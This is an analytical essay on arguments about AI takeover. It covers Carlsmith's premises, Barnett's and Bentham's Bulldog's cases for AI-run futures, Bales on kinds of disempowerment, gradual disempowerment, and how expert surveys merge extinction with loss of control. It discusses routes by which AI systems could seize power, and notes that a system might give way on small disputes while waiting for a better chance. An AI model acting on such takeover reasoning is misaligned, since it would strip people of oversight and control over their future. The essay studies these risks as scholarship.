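Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, makes a case for optimism that doesn't depend on all minds converging. He argues that even a civilisation of paperclip makers could be conscious and enjoy its work, though he suspects many people picture a misaligned AI as a machine obsessed with paperclips and conclude that its future would be worthless. He doesn't find a person's desire for a luxury watch much worthier than a machine's desire for a paperclip. He also doubts that consciousness is so rare that it would arise only if humans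 planned for it. Many people believe that octopuses and humans are both conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. If so, consciousness evolved more than once. Barnett also expects developers to train AI systems largely on human data, so even misaligned systems would probably have values built from human concepts.

Barnett also asks what people would do with the universe if they kept control of it. Total utilitarians, who judge a world by the sum of well-being in it, would want to fill it with happy beings, but few people are total utilitarians. Barnett expects most people to spend their wealth on themselves and their families. The number of conscious machines would then depend mainly on whether they were cheaper to run than unconscious ones, and that would be much the same under AI rule. He concludes that, from a total utilitarian perspective, aligning AI with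 human preferences could be good or bad on balance, with no strong reason to expect either. If he is right, a takeover needn't greatly reduce the expected value of the future on that view, and premise 6 is doubtful.

Barnett quotes Christiano's earlier reply to this kind of optimism. People who expect to be happy for their AI descendants may be thinking of children, but Christiano thought companies were just as good a comparison. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett answers that the automated PepsiCo could still be conscious. It could, but a conscious system might not want good things, and might create vast numbers of suffering workers if suffering made them more productive. Barnett is also discussing misaligned systems in general, while premise 6 applies only to those that have taken power from people and kept it, which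 are likely to be worse than average.

Barnett is right that the future under AI rule has to be compared with what people would otherwise achieve. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, takes this comparison further. Writing under a pseudonym, the author argues that in the best future humans are "disempowered in some sense", because AI systems with better judgement make most of the high-stakes decisions. The essay compares three worlds. The best is one that AI systems optimise for the correct moral values. A world based on a compromise between reasonable moral views has less than 10% of that value. A world that nobody steers towards any particular values, which is the author's guess about what happens if people don't hand over power, has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Human control would then achieve less than a hundredth of what is possible:

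0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

These are guesses, but even if they are roughly right and people would otherwise waste nearly everything, an unwanted takeover could still destroy a lot of value. People who have power can decide to hand it over later, and a takeover would remove that choice. If there were a 10% chance that they would eventually hand it over wisely and reach the best future, that chance alone would be worth a tenth of the best future, ten times as much as the unguided world.

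Bentham's Bulldog also sets conditions for handing over power to AI systems. There should be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. They should be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values, and otherwise consistent in what they want, and they should have shown good judgement in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. Systems that had seized power against human wishes would fail the first condition and might well fail others. The essay is a strong argument against permanent human control, but it gives little reason to expect a good outcome from the kind of takeover in Carlsmith's premise.

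### Whether people could live well without power

*Levels of Doom*, a forum post about how people confuse these outcomes, notes that many people already "feel both disempowered and OK". Most people have almost no influence over their government, let alone over the future of civilisation, and their lives can still go well. If AI systems ran the world competently and kept everyone prosperous, many people might not notice much difference. Bentham's Bulldog similarly compares the situation to representative democracy, in which voters already leave most decisions to others.

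Voters can dismiss their representatives, and even a person with no influence lives among institutions that need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human labour and thought. Someone who never votes still benefits from this dependence, because a government that needs workers has a reason to keep them healthy. If AI systems did all the work, that reason would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually become unable even to feed and protect themselves.

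The welfare of people without power would be insecure, but not necessarily low. Pet owners look after animals that do no useful work. AI systems that cared about people might look after them too, but people couldn't make them continue if they stopped caring.

*Levels of Doom* answers the objection with a more demanding standard. It counts a future as good for humanity only if people who want to can grow into far more capable beings, with no fixed limit on how much they matter in the long run. If AI systems kept people as they were, or let them grow only into ornamental roles, the future would fall short of that standard even if those people were comfortable and not unhappy. The post concedes that not everyone will mind disempowerment.

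The scale of the future gives another reason to doubt that contentment is enough. Redwood Research thinks keeping the Earth in good condition would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Suppose people lived happily on Earth for as long as it lasted, while the systems turned everything else into something worthless. If the value of the future were proportional to the resources put to good use, humanity would have kept less than a billionth of what it might have had. That would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody alive had any complaint. But someone who cares how well people live, and not how many more could have existed, might see no catastrophe.

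The disagreement is over whether losing control would be a catastrophe even if people lived well. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, lists three results that would make it especially plausible to call an AI takeover an ethical catastrophe: humanity's loss of control over its future, disenfranchisement that leaves people unable to flourish, and extinction. If people flourished under AI rule, the loss of control would be the only one of these reasons left for calling the takeover a catastrophe.

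### Whether humans have a right to rule

Some critics would ask why humans should be in charge. Barnett thinks it highly plausible that misaligned AI systems would have as much right as people to exist and satisfy their preferences. He considers it speciesist to insist on preserving humanity when an AI civilisation might be just as valuable. Bentham's Bulldog suggests extending the liberal tradition by giving political rights to digital minds that have interests. Because such minds could greatly outnumber people, they would eventually make almost all the decisions.

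Carlsmith grants much of this. He accepts that sophisticated AI systems may have just claims to autonomy and political rights, and that people could seriously harm them by training and containing them without regard for their interests. He says he isn't relying on a deep human right to power over AI systems. He wants people to keep control until they understand their options, including sharing power, well enough to choose wisely.

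Waiting may do harm, though, and some of that harm would fall on the AI systems. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the danger of creating misaligned systems interacts with the danger of mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. They think that if people do create systems that deserve moral consideration, avoiding both dangers would be extremely challenging. Carlsmith hopes that alignment helps with both, because having a system do what people want is less troubling if the system wants to do it too. The problem would remain for systems that don't want to, and those are the ones people have most reason to contain.

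The premise can still hold despite the objection, because it is about how good the future would be, while the objection is about who is entitled to decide. Overthrowing a king who has no right to his throne may still bring on a dark age. And even if AI systems had equal rights, that wouldn't justify excluding humans from power forever.

The objection is stronger against anyone who defends the premise by claiming that human self-government is valuable in itself. They have to explain why it is more valuable than government by other beings with similar interests, and which humans would be governing. *Misalignment or misuse?* warns that a fully aligned AGI would pursue human goals, and that plausibly no human is trustworthy enough to have that much power. If a small group controlled such a system, humanity wouldn't have lost power to machines, but most people would be no freer to govern themselves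 than if it had.

### Whether extinction needs a value premise too

Someone who adds the extinction step might hope to avoid all these disputes. If AI systems killed everyone, eight billion people would die. That would be terrible on nearly every moral view, so nobody needs a theory about the far future to condemn it.

Whether surviving without power would be an *existential* catastrophe depends on the long-term future, and philosophers disagree about whether even extinction would be one. Thorstad lists several ways to deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic. He cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the idea that improving the lives of people who would otherwise not exist doesn't make the world better, and David Benatar for the possibility that humanity's descendants would suffer. He also mentions that posthuman successors might be wiser and more numerous than humans.

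Thorstad only lists these positions, because he criticizes Carlsmith on other grounds. He presents them as ways to reject the catastrophe premise, but that premise is about disempowerment, which humanity might survive. Each position has different implications if people survive.

The idea Thorstad attributes to Narveson and Frick makes it hard to count the absence of future people as a loss. If people survived a takeover, there would be future people, and their lives might go badly. But the takeover would affect who met whom and which children were born, so most of those people would never have existed if humans had kept power. A defender of the idea could say the takeover hadn't made them worse off, as long as their lives were worth living. Benatar's worry, by contrast, might make survival under careless rulers look worse than extinction, because more generations would suffer. The possibility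 of better successors counts against the catastrophe premise to the same extent whether or not people survive, because it depends on who uses the universe and how well.

Barnett contrasts extinction by AI with extinction by asteroid. An asteroid would leave no civilisation on Earth, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would remain and would probably spread their own civilisation through space. We would need to know what that civilisation was like to judge how much the long-run future had lost. Premise 6 raises the same question about takeovers that people survive. Adding extinction to the argument therefore brings wide agreement that the deaths would be bad, but does not settle the dispute about the long-run future.

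### The outcomes under three standards

The table compares a permanent AI takeover that people survive with one in which everyone dies.

| Standard | People survive | Everyone dies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | Anything from comfort to misery | Eight billion deaths | Usually very large |
| Value of the long-run future | Depends mostly on what AI systems do with the universe | Depends almost entirely on what AI systems do with the universe | Usually small |
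| Human self-government | Lost for good | Lost for good | Almost none |

People now alive have the most at stake in whether humanity is disempowered or goes extinct. Most would much rather live under AI systems than die, unless the systems treated them badly enough.

Extinction and disempowerment are closer in long-run value, because people would control so little of the universe in either case. But if the AI systems spared people because they cared about them, the systems might also make better use of the rest of the universe. Survival would then be a sign of a better future, though not its cause. The two outcomes are also nearly equal in long-run value only if the loss of power is permanent. Survivors might regain power even after seeming to lose it forever, which extinction would rule out. Even a one in a thousand chance of recovering the whole future would be worth a million times as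 much as a secure billionth of it.

Judged by self-government alone, a permanent loss of power is as bad as extinction, because people have no say in either case. But many people also value humanity's continued existence, apart from anyone's welfare or freedom. They would consider survival without power a grave loss, but extinction a far greater one.

### When the number of deaths should change a decision

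Redwood Research thinks that disagreements about the death toll of an AI takeover should rarely change what people do. It thinks this holds on typical worldviews even if one side expects extinction after 10% of takeovers and the other after 90%.

This seems right for some people. Someone who cares most about the long-run future, and expects AI systems to waste it, has nearly the same reason to prevent a takeover at either figure, because the death toll adds relatively little to what they already expect to lose. The same is true of someone who cares most about self-government.

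It is wrong for someone who cares only about people now alive and has to weigh a takeover against other ways of dying. Suppose that delaying advanced AI would cut the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, but would also postpone medical advances that would have saved 40 million people. Both numbers are only for illustration. If a takeover would kill 25% of eight billion people, the delay prevents an expected 20 million deaths and costs 40 million lives:

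0.01 × 0.25 × 8 billion = 20 million

If a takeover would kill 90% of people, the delay prevents 72 million deaths and is worthwhile. If it would kill about half, as Redwood Research estimates, the delay does as much harm as good. This comparison leaves out how well the survivors would live, which could also change the answer.

The choice can reverse in the same way for people who want above all to preserve the species. Barnett says they would accept a 100-year delay to a cure for ageing, and billions of early deaths, if the delay lowered the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. Suppose one point is the smallest reduction they would accept, and the delay would lower the probability of a takeover by five points. If a tenth of takeovers led to extinction, the delay would lower the probability of extinction by only half a point, and they should refuse it. If nine tenths did,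 the delay would lower it by 4.5 points, and they should accept.

Deaths also matter more when a decision can't prevent a takeover but can affect what happens during or after one. Redwood Research notes that some measures could save lives without stopping AI systems from taking power in the long run. Protection against engineered pandemics might be one. A government facing AI systems it could no longer dislodge would have to decide whether to fight on or negotiate, and the likely death toll of each option would be among the most important things to know.

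Redwood Research's claim also depends on something close to the catastrophe premise, because the death toll makes little difference only if the future would be much worse whether or not people survived. Barnett doubts that the future would be clearly worse and gives a lot of weight to people now alive, so he can't treat their deaths as unimportant. If AI systems would use the universe about as well as people would, much of what makes a takeover bad is the harm to people now alive, and whether the systems would kill them matters a great deal.

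## How much the word disempowerment covers

Someone who says that AI will disempower humanity might mean that people will live as slaves, or that they will live comfortably but no longer make the large decisions about their planet. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several meanings of the word. He also points out that writers on takeover have worked hard to show that AI systems might gain enormous power, but have said much less about why people would then lose theirs.

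### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Roughly, one party has power over another if it can get the other to do things they otherwise wouldn't. In an example Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, a basketball coach has this kind of power over a team, but the players agree to it and the coach uses it for their good, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. Bales reserves the word *domination* for illegitimate power over people. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests it matters whether its holders can ignore the interests of the people under it.

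Bales credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with the view that someone who is able to control people can dominate them without ever using that ability. Bales thinks people would fairly clearly be dominated in this sense once AI systems ran crucial parts of the economy and the armed forces, so he concentrates on whether the systems would actually exercise control. If the systems never used their power, people would be dominated in Pettit's sense but not disempowered in Dung's.

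*Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good life, such as by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worthwhile. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's collective loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales notes that much of the discussion of takeover is about disenfranchisement. People could be disenfranchised but not incapacitated under an AI government that looked after them well, or incapacitated but not disenfranchised in a famine that left human governments in charge.

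Even careful writers can confuse disenfranchisement with incapacitation. *Misalignment or misuse?* cites Bales when it lists what would make a takeover catastrophic, but it uses "disenfranchisement" to mean being deprived of the capacity to lead a flourishing life. Bales calls that incapacitation, and people who are disenfranchised in his sense might still flourish.

### Why powerful machines need not mean powerless people

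A simple argument that AI will disempower humans is that AI systems will gain power, and people will therefore lose it, because whenever one party gains power another loses it. Bales shows that this argument uses "power" in two senses. Power *over* someone, if it is illegitimate, disempowers that person. But one party can gain power *to* do things without another losing it. When a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before.

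Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, so it doesn't show that anyone else loses power. Gallow and Tarsney make similar points, but Bales also asks what would repair the argument.

One way to repair the argument is to show that AI systems would want power over people as a means to other goals, either to use human labour or to stop people from interfering. This reasoning works only for moderately powerful systems. Weak systems couldn't control people, and very strong ones might have little use for human labour and little to fear from human anger. Bales calls this middle range the Goldilocks zone and isn't sure it exists. Even if it does, a system might pass through it and then leave people alone.

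Force would also have to work better than trade. Countries often get more from their neighbours by trading with them than by invading them, because war is expensive and the aggressor may lose. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people would have the help of any AI systems they still controlled. If there were several powerful systems, people might ally with some against others. Bales adds that trade can also be a way of exerting power, but anyone who argues this has to explain how an economic relationship would leave people powerless.

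The other way to repair the argument is to show that AI systems would take things people need, or change the world in ways that harm them, while pursuing their own goals. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, since a system can use up farmland even if what the farmers do has no bearing on its goals, but it does depend on how much those goals demand. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that has to advise on one trade within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible, by any means, forever. Only the second kind of goal gives a system much reason to take nearly everything.

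Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions about very capable systems with unbounded goals, but he thinks the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He sets extinction aside, but says disenfranchisement could make it more likely, because people who want humanity to continue now make many important decisions, and a takeover would remove that protection.

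### Five cases

The table applies the broad meaning of disempowerment, the loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, to five ways AI systems might end up with power. The last column concerns Carlsmith's fifth premise, that misaligned power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone.

| What happens | Is humanity disempowered? | Does misaligned power-seeking explain it? | Is the fifth premise true? |
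|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power by force | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the loss is permanent |
| AI systems seize power without bloodshed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the loss is permanent |
| People gradually lose influence by relying on AI | Yes, once they can no longer recover it | It need not | No, unless power-seeking brought it about |
| People share power with AI systems they can't remove | Partly | Yes | No, as long as people keep a real share |
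| People freely hand power to AI systems | Yes, if they can't take it back | No | No |

If AI systems took control without violence, by buying and bargaining, many people might end up richer than before. Such a takeover would fit the fifth premise as well as a war would. It fits the fourth less neatly, because it might never do a trillion dollars of damage. But Carlsmith offers that figure only as an illustration of high impact, so it would be pedantic to exclude a takeover for falling short of it.

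#### Gradual loss through reliance on AI

The gradual route could begin in the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports that in the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, firms that used them would outcompete firms that kept human staff, and people would lose wages and then spending power.

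Governments would change for similar reasons. A state funded by oil revenue can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies could do the same. It might pay everyone a generous income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

If the loss became irreversible, humanity would be disempowered in much the same sense as after a coup, but the fifth premise would be false. Carlsmith says his estimate leaves out scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking.

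Whether the drift would go that far is disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and Jedlička thinks that expecting very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They expect those who hold out against automation to lose to those who don't, and AI-run security forces to make protest less effective, though they think people can still intervene. They and Jedlička disagree mainly about how often resistance would succeed.

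Disempowerment could also result from a combination of reliance and power-seeking. Carlsmith points out that automated factories, vehicles and power grids would be much easier for a misaligned system to take over than ones that need human workers. If people had already automated most of the economy for their own reasons, a fairly modest power grab might complete their disempowerment. Whether the fifth premise was true would then depend on how much of the disempowerment one attributed to the power grab.

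#### Shared power

Carlsmith imagines people compromising with a misaligned system that they can't remove. The system would have gained its share of power through misaligned power-seeking, but people would still have a share too, so they wouldn't have been fully disempowered.

It is unclear how small humanity's share of power can get before humanity counts as disempowered. Bales describes a future in which people control most of the Earth and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The AI systems might leave the Earth to people because they care slightly about them, or because people have weapons that make the planet not worth taking. Bales considers humanity largely disenfranchised in this future, since it has no say over nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. He leaves it somewhat open whether humanity is also disempowered,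 and suggests that the word is more reasonable the more undesirable the arrangement is.

That suggestion would blur two premises of Carlsmith's argument, the fifth being that people lose power and the sixth that this loss is a catastrophe. If people have to decide how bad an arrangement is before they can call it disempowerment, they are already judging part of the sixth premise when they assess the fifth. A reader who doubted that the arrangement was bad might then lower the probabilities of both premises, counting the same doubt twice.

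#### Freely chosen transfers

People who freely and permanently hand their power to AI systems are still disempowered, although their consent affects whether anyone has wronged them. Someone who willingly gives up the right to vote for good can't vote afterwards. If people could take their power back from the AI systems whenever they liked, they would only have delegated it.

It may also be hard to tell whether a choice was free. People born after an irrevocable transfer would never have agreed to it. AI systems might also influence what people want and believe, and Bales notes that they could steer civilisation this way while people still made the decisions. Carlsmith's distinction between intended and unintended power-seeking also has a hard case, in which a developer thinks a system will probably seek power and deploys it anyway. The rest of humanity would have had no part in that choice.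 Carlsmith counts the result as unintended, but admits that this isn't especially principled.

### The cost of breadth

Counting gradual loss as disempowerment raises the probability of disempowerment without making AI systems any more likely to seek power. Suppose there is a 5% chance that power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity, and a separate 10% chance that reliance on AI does so without any power-seeking. These figures are only for illustration. The total is then:

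5% + 10% = 15%

Instrumental convergence supports only the 5% risk from power-seeking AI. The other 10% depends on claims about wages, taxes, competition and politics. Someone could therefore reject instrumental convergence and still accept the 10%, or be confident that workers and voters will keep their influence and still accept the 5%. Quoting 15% as the danger from power-seeking AI would triple the figure that the argument supports.

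Redwood Research's guess about how often extinction would follow a takeover can't be used for the 10%, where the threat to people would take other forms. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, or that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction, but they don't say how often it would.

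### Whether a mild outcome is standing in for a terrible one

The word's breadth can also mislead people about how bad the outcome is. In an online discussion of Dung's paper, one reader distinguished two futures that "disempowerment" might describe. In the first, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In the second, AI systems keep people in permanent poverty and oppression. The reader more or less expected the first future and considered it acceptable, but thought the second was much worse and less likely. The reader objected that an argument could establish disempowerment in the broad sense, which covers both futures, and leave people thinking it had established the second.

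A small share of a much larger economy could indeed make people rich. If people received all of the world's income today, and the economy then grew a thousandfold while their share fell to 1%, their total income would still be ten times what it is now:

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Kulveit and colleagues call a decline like this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy. They still consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the economy towards what they wanted.

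Dung conceded that his definition could have been clearer and said he mainly meant extinction or permanent oppression. He thought the ambiguity affected only the premise that misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity. But his argument uses instrumental convergence to support that premise, and it is easier to show that AI systems would want most of the world's resources than that they would want to oppress everyone. Dung accepted that someone who expected the systems to compromise with people should find the comfortable future much more likely than the terrible one.

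The objection is weaker against Carlsmith, because he states the move from lost power to catastrophe as a separate premise that readers can reject. It applies most clearly when someone illustrates a probability of disempowerment with a scenario in which everyone dies.

#### What the qualifiers exclude

A defender of the broad term can reply that the argument is only about disempowerment that is permanent, is imposed by AI systems, and affects nearly all humans. These qualifiers exclude many kinds of disempowerment, but few of those are the kinds the objection was about.

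The word "permanent" excludes a takeover that people eventually reverse, and cases where AI systems control people for a while and then stop. Permanent disempowerment can still include a comfortable life without power, since such a life could last as long as a miserable one.

Even if permanently disempowered people were comfortable at first, their comfort might not last. The reader who objected to Dung's definition argued that AI systems would usually prefer compromise to war, since war is wasteful even between parties with nothing in common. Another participant asked how people could know that systems which agreed to peace wouldn't dispossess them later, once the systems were stronger. If people had no way to enforce the agreement, a comfortable start would be weak evidence of a comfortable future. This worry is serious, but it needs its own argument, because "permanent" means only that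 people stay out of power and doesn't specify how the systems will treat them.

"Imposed" excludes a transfer of power that people freely and knowingly chose. A takeover by systems that then treated people well would still be imposed, so the qualifier does not rule out the kind of case the objection describes. It is also hard to apply to gradual loss of power, because people might choose every step, from using AI assistants to automating government ministries, without choosing the result.

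"Nearly all" excludes the takeover of one country. On one reading, it also excludes a dictatorship whose ruler controls obedient machines, which *Misalignment or misuse?* treats as a separate danger. But almost everyone would lose power under such a ruler, so the number of people affected may not be enough to exclude it. Carlsmith's fifth premise excludes it more reliably because it requires that misaligned AI systems do the disempowering. A benevolent AI government would affect everybody, so it also meets the "nearly all" condition.

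The qualifiers specify how long the loss lasts, who agreed to it and how many people it affects, but not how well people live afterwards or what happens to the rest of the future. To exclude the benign cases, a definition would have to mention one of the last two, and anyone who used it would need evidence that AI systems would treat people badly or waste the future.

### Judging whether it has happened

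Extinction is much easier to judge than disempowerment. Anyone alive in 2070 could confirm that humanity had not gone extinct, although nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction.

A forecaster could probably recognise a violent seizure of power, but not tell whether it was permanent. A gradual loss of power is harder to recognise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional, with many systems involved and no single defining event. There might be no particular year in which people stopped being in charge, and the economy could be booming throughout.

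*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several things to measure, including the AI share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much widely read or watched material people still produce, and the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. But Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often nothing outside these systems to compare them with, and they list as a research question the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened.

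Any single measure of disempowerment could give the wrong answer. Suppose a forecasting question counted humanity as disempowered if people received less than 1% of the world's income. That would include a world where people were a tiny part of the economy but could still switch the AI systems off by a vote, but exclude one where AI systems ruled and paid people half of all income as pensions.

A more direct test of whether people still had control would be to overrule the systems and see what happened. But winning a small dispute wouldn't show that people could win a large one, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would have reason to give way on small matters. People who relied on AI systems for news and advice might also struggle to notice that they had lost control.

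Carlsmith says his premises aren't stated precisely enough for a prediction market. He encourages others to write more exact versions, but warns that too much precision can artificially narrow the range of scenarios. A question about whether armed AI systems will depose governments would be fairly easy to settle, but it would miss quiet takeovers. Asking whether humanity still controls its future would include them, but forecasters who agreed about every law, wage and election might still disagree on the answer.

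## Survey questions that combine extinction and disempowerment

The most quoted figures on how much danger AI researchers see in their field come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times, and since 2022 it has asked about extinction and disempowerment in a single question. The results show that many researchers take the possibility of one or the other seriously, but not how likely they think extinction is.

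### How the wording developed

The 2016 survey asked about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave that outcome 5%. Extinction was only an example, so respondents could also have counted a permanent machine dictatorship or a war that killed half of humanity.

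AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the previous survey's questions and again went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, these were meant to check whether "extremely bad" included many futures less bad than extinction. The new questions had medians of 5% and 10%, so AI Impacts guessed that many of the "extremely bad" answers referred to disasters on the level of extinction.

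This check could help rule out that respondents were mostly thinking of milder harms, such as decades of mass unemployment. But it couldn't show that they were thinking of extinction, because the new questions also cover futures in which people survive.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from autumn 2023. The survey covered six publication venues instead of two and added a version of the combined question with a deadline. Each respondent saw one randomly assigned version. All the versions use the same words for the outcome but differ in the cause or period they specify.

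| Version | Cause and period | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 149 answers, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 answers, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Century | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | 655 answers, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

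In 2022, 738 researchers took part, about 17% of those invited. In 2023 it was 2,778, or 15%.

AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%, and 51% of them put the probability at 10% or more.

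The mean rose by only about two percentage points in a year, so the doubling of the median doesn't show that researchers had become twice as worried. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, if the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, explained in the organization's *FAQ* in October 2025 that they asked about more than extinction because the interest was in scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", whether or not everyone is dead. She acknowledges that this makes it unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote about other risks in comments, and AI researchers she hears from seem to worry more about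 those.

### What the combined question measures

Someone who answers the question consistently is adding two probabilities:

P(answer) = P(extinction) + P(people survive, but with an equally permanent and severe loss of power)

Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, both answer 10%. Anna thinks that AI systems would have no reason to keep people alive. Ben thinks the systems would take over and then mostly ignore people.

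| | Extinction | Survival without power | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 9.5% | 10% |

Anna thinks extinction is 19 times as likely as Ben does. With a world population of eight billion, her estimate implies 760 million expected deaths from extinction and his implies 40 million. Yet on the combined question, a survey of a thousand Annas would produce the same median and mean as a survey of a thousand Bens. From the published figure, we can conclude only that the median respondent's probability of extinction is no higher than 10%, and it could be close to zero.

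Adding the medians from separate questions about the two outcomes also wouldn't reliably give the median for the combined question. Suppose one researcher gives 10% to extinction and 0% to disempowerment without extinction, another gives the reverse, and a third gives 0% to both. The median for each outcome is 0%, but the median for the combined question is 10%. Means can be added this way, so if AI Impacts asked a random group of respondents about extinction alone, it could subtract their mean from the mean for the combined question to estimate roughly how the total divides.

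Another difficulty is that respondents must decide for themselves what counts as "similarly" severe. Suppose Clara gives a 1% chance to extinction and a 20% chance to a future in which AI systems rule permanently and people live comfortably. She should answer 21% if she thinks losing power is as severe as extinction however well people live, and 1% if she thinks it is much less severe when they live comfortably. To answer, she has to decide whether something close to Carlsmith's catastrophe premise is true, and the survey doesn't record her decision.

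This is one reason not to give much weight to the similarity between the 5% median in the early surveys and Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5%. His figure for disempowerment includes Clara's comfortable future, and he judges separately whether such a future is a catastrophe. His estimate also covers only the period up to 2070, while the general question has no deadline.

The general question also covers routes to disaster that Carlsmith's estimate leaves out, such as an engineered virus or a gradual loss of influence without any power-seeking. Grace and colleagues separately asked which traits some of the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043. Of the eleven traits, the median respondent considered only one, taking actions to attain power, less likely than not. So a researcher can give a high probability in answer to the general question without being convinced by arguments from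 instrumental convergence. The version that asks about loss of control is closer to those arguments, though people might also lose control of systems that weren't seeking power.

Other surveys have borrowed the combined question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 researchers and experts about "humanity's downfall", defined as extinction before 2050 or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. "Control over the future" is easier to understand than "disempowerment", but the question still combines both outcomes. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the probability at 60–80%, but their answers don't show whether they expect extinction or loss of control.

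*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The 10% in the title matches the median in the fourth survey. Like the human answers, it can't be divided between extinction and disempowerment, because respondents give a single combined probability.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

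Any catastrophe that results from people's inability to control advanced AI also results from AI advances, so respondents should give the control version of the question no higher a probability than the general version. In both 2022 and 2023 they gave it a higher one, with a median of 10% compared with 5%. Grace (2022) described the result as "weirdly more".

Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. In 2022, when each group had around 150 people, chance could account for the gap between the means. Based on the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the versions drew the same average answer. For 2023, when the groups were much larger, the corresponding figure is below 1%, so the version people saw probably did affect their answers.

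The difference in medians makes the effect look larger than it is. In 2023, 51.4% of people who saw the control version answered 10% or more. The share was below half for both of the other versions, and the lower of the two was 41.2%. The means, 19.4% and 16.2%, are a better guide to the size of the effect.

One explanation is that a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. A person asked about "future AI advances" might think of better translation software, while a person asked about losing control is already picturing how things could go wrong. Another is that some respondents read the control version as a conditional question and estimated the chance of catastrophe *if* people lose control, rather than the chance that people lose control and catastrophe follows. The conditional probability could easily be higher. The results don't show which explanation is right, but under either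 one, some respondents weren't adding up the chances of separate possibilities.

The mean for the century version was lower than for the general version, as expected for a question covering a shorter period, but only by about two percentage points. Either respondents expected most of the risk to fall within a hundred years, or many of them gave the time limit little thought.

The question about "extremely bad" outcomes raises a similar problem. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the probability in its answers is for extinction or comparable disempowerment, because the medians are close. But in 2023 its mean was 9.0%, well below the 16.2% for the general version, even though extinction and anything equally severe should count as extremely bad. Respondents also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised their answers if it had any effect.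 The format may explain the lower mean, because dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people leave room for the good ones, which they may not think of when asked about a single disaster.

If so, asking about extinction alone might not produce a lower figure either. "Everyone dies" is more vivid than a phrase with three modifiers, and some people might give it a higher probability than they gave the combined outcome.

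### How news reports shortened the question

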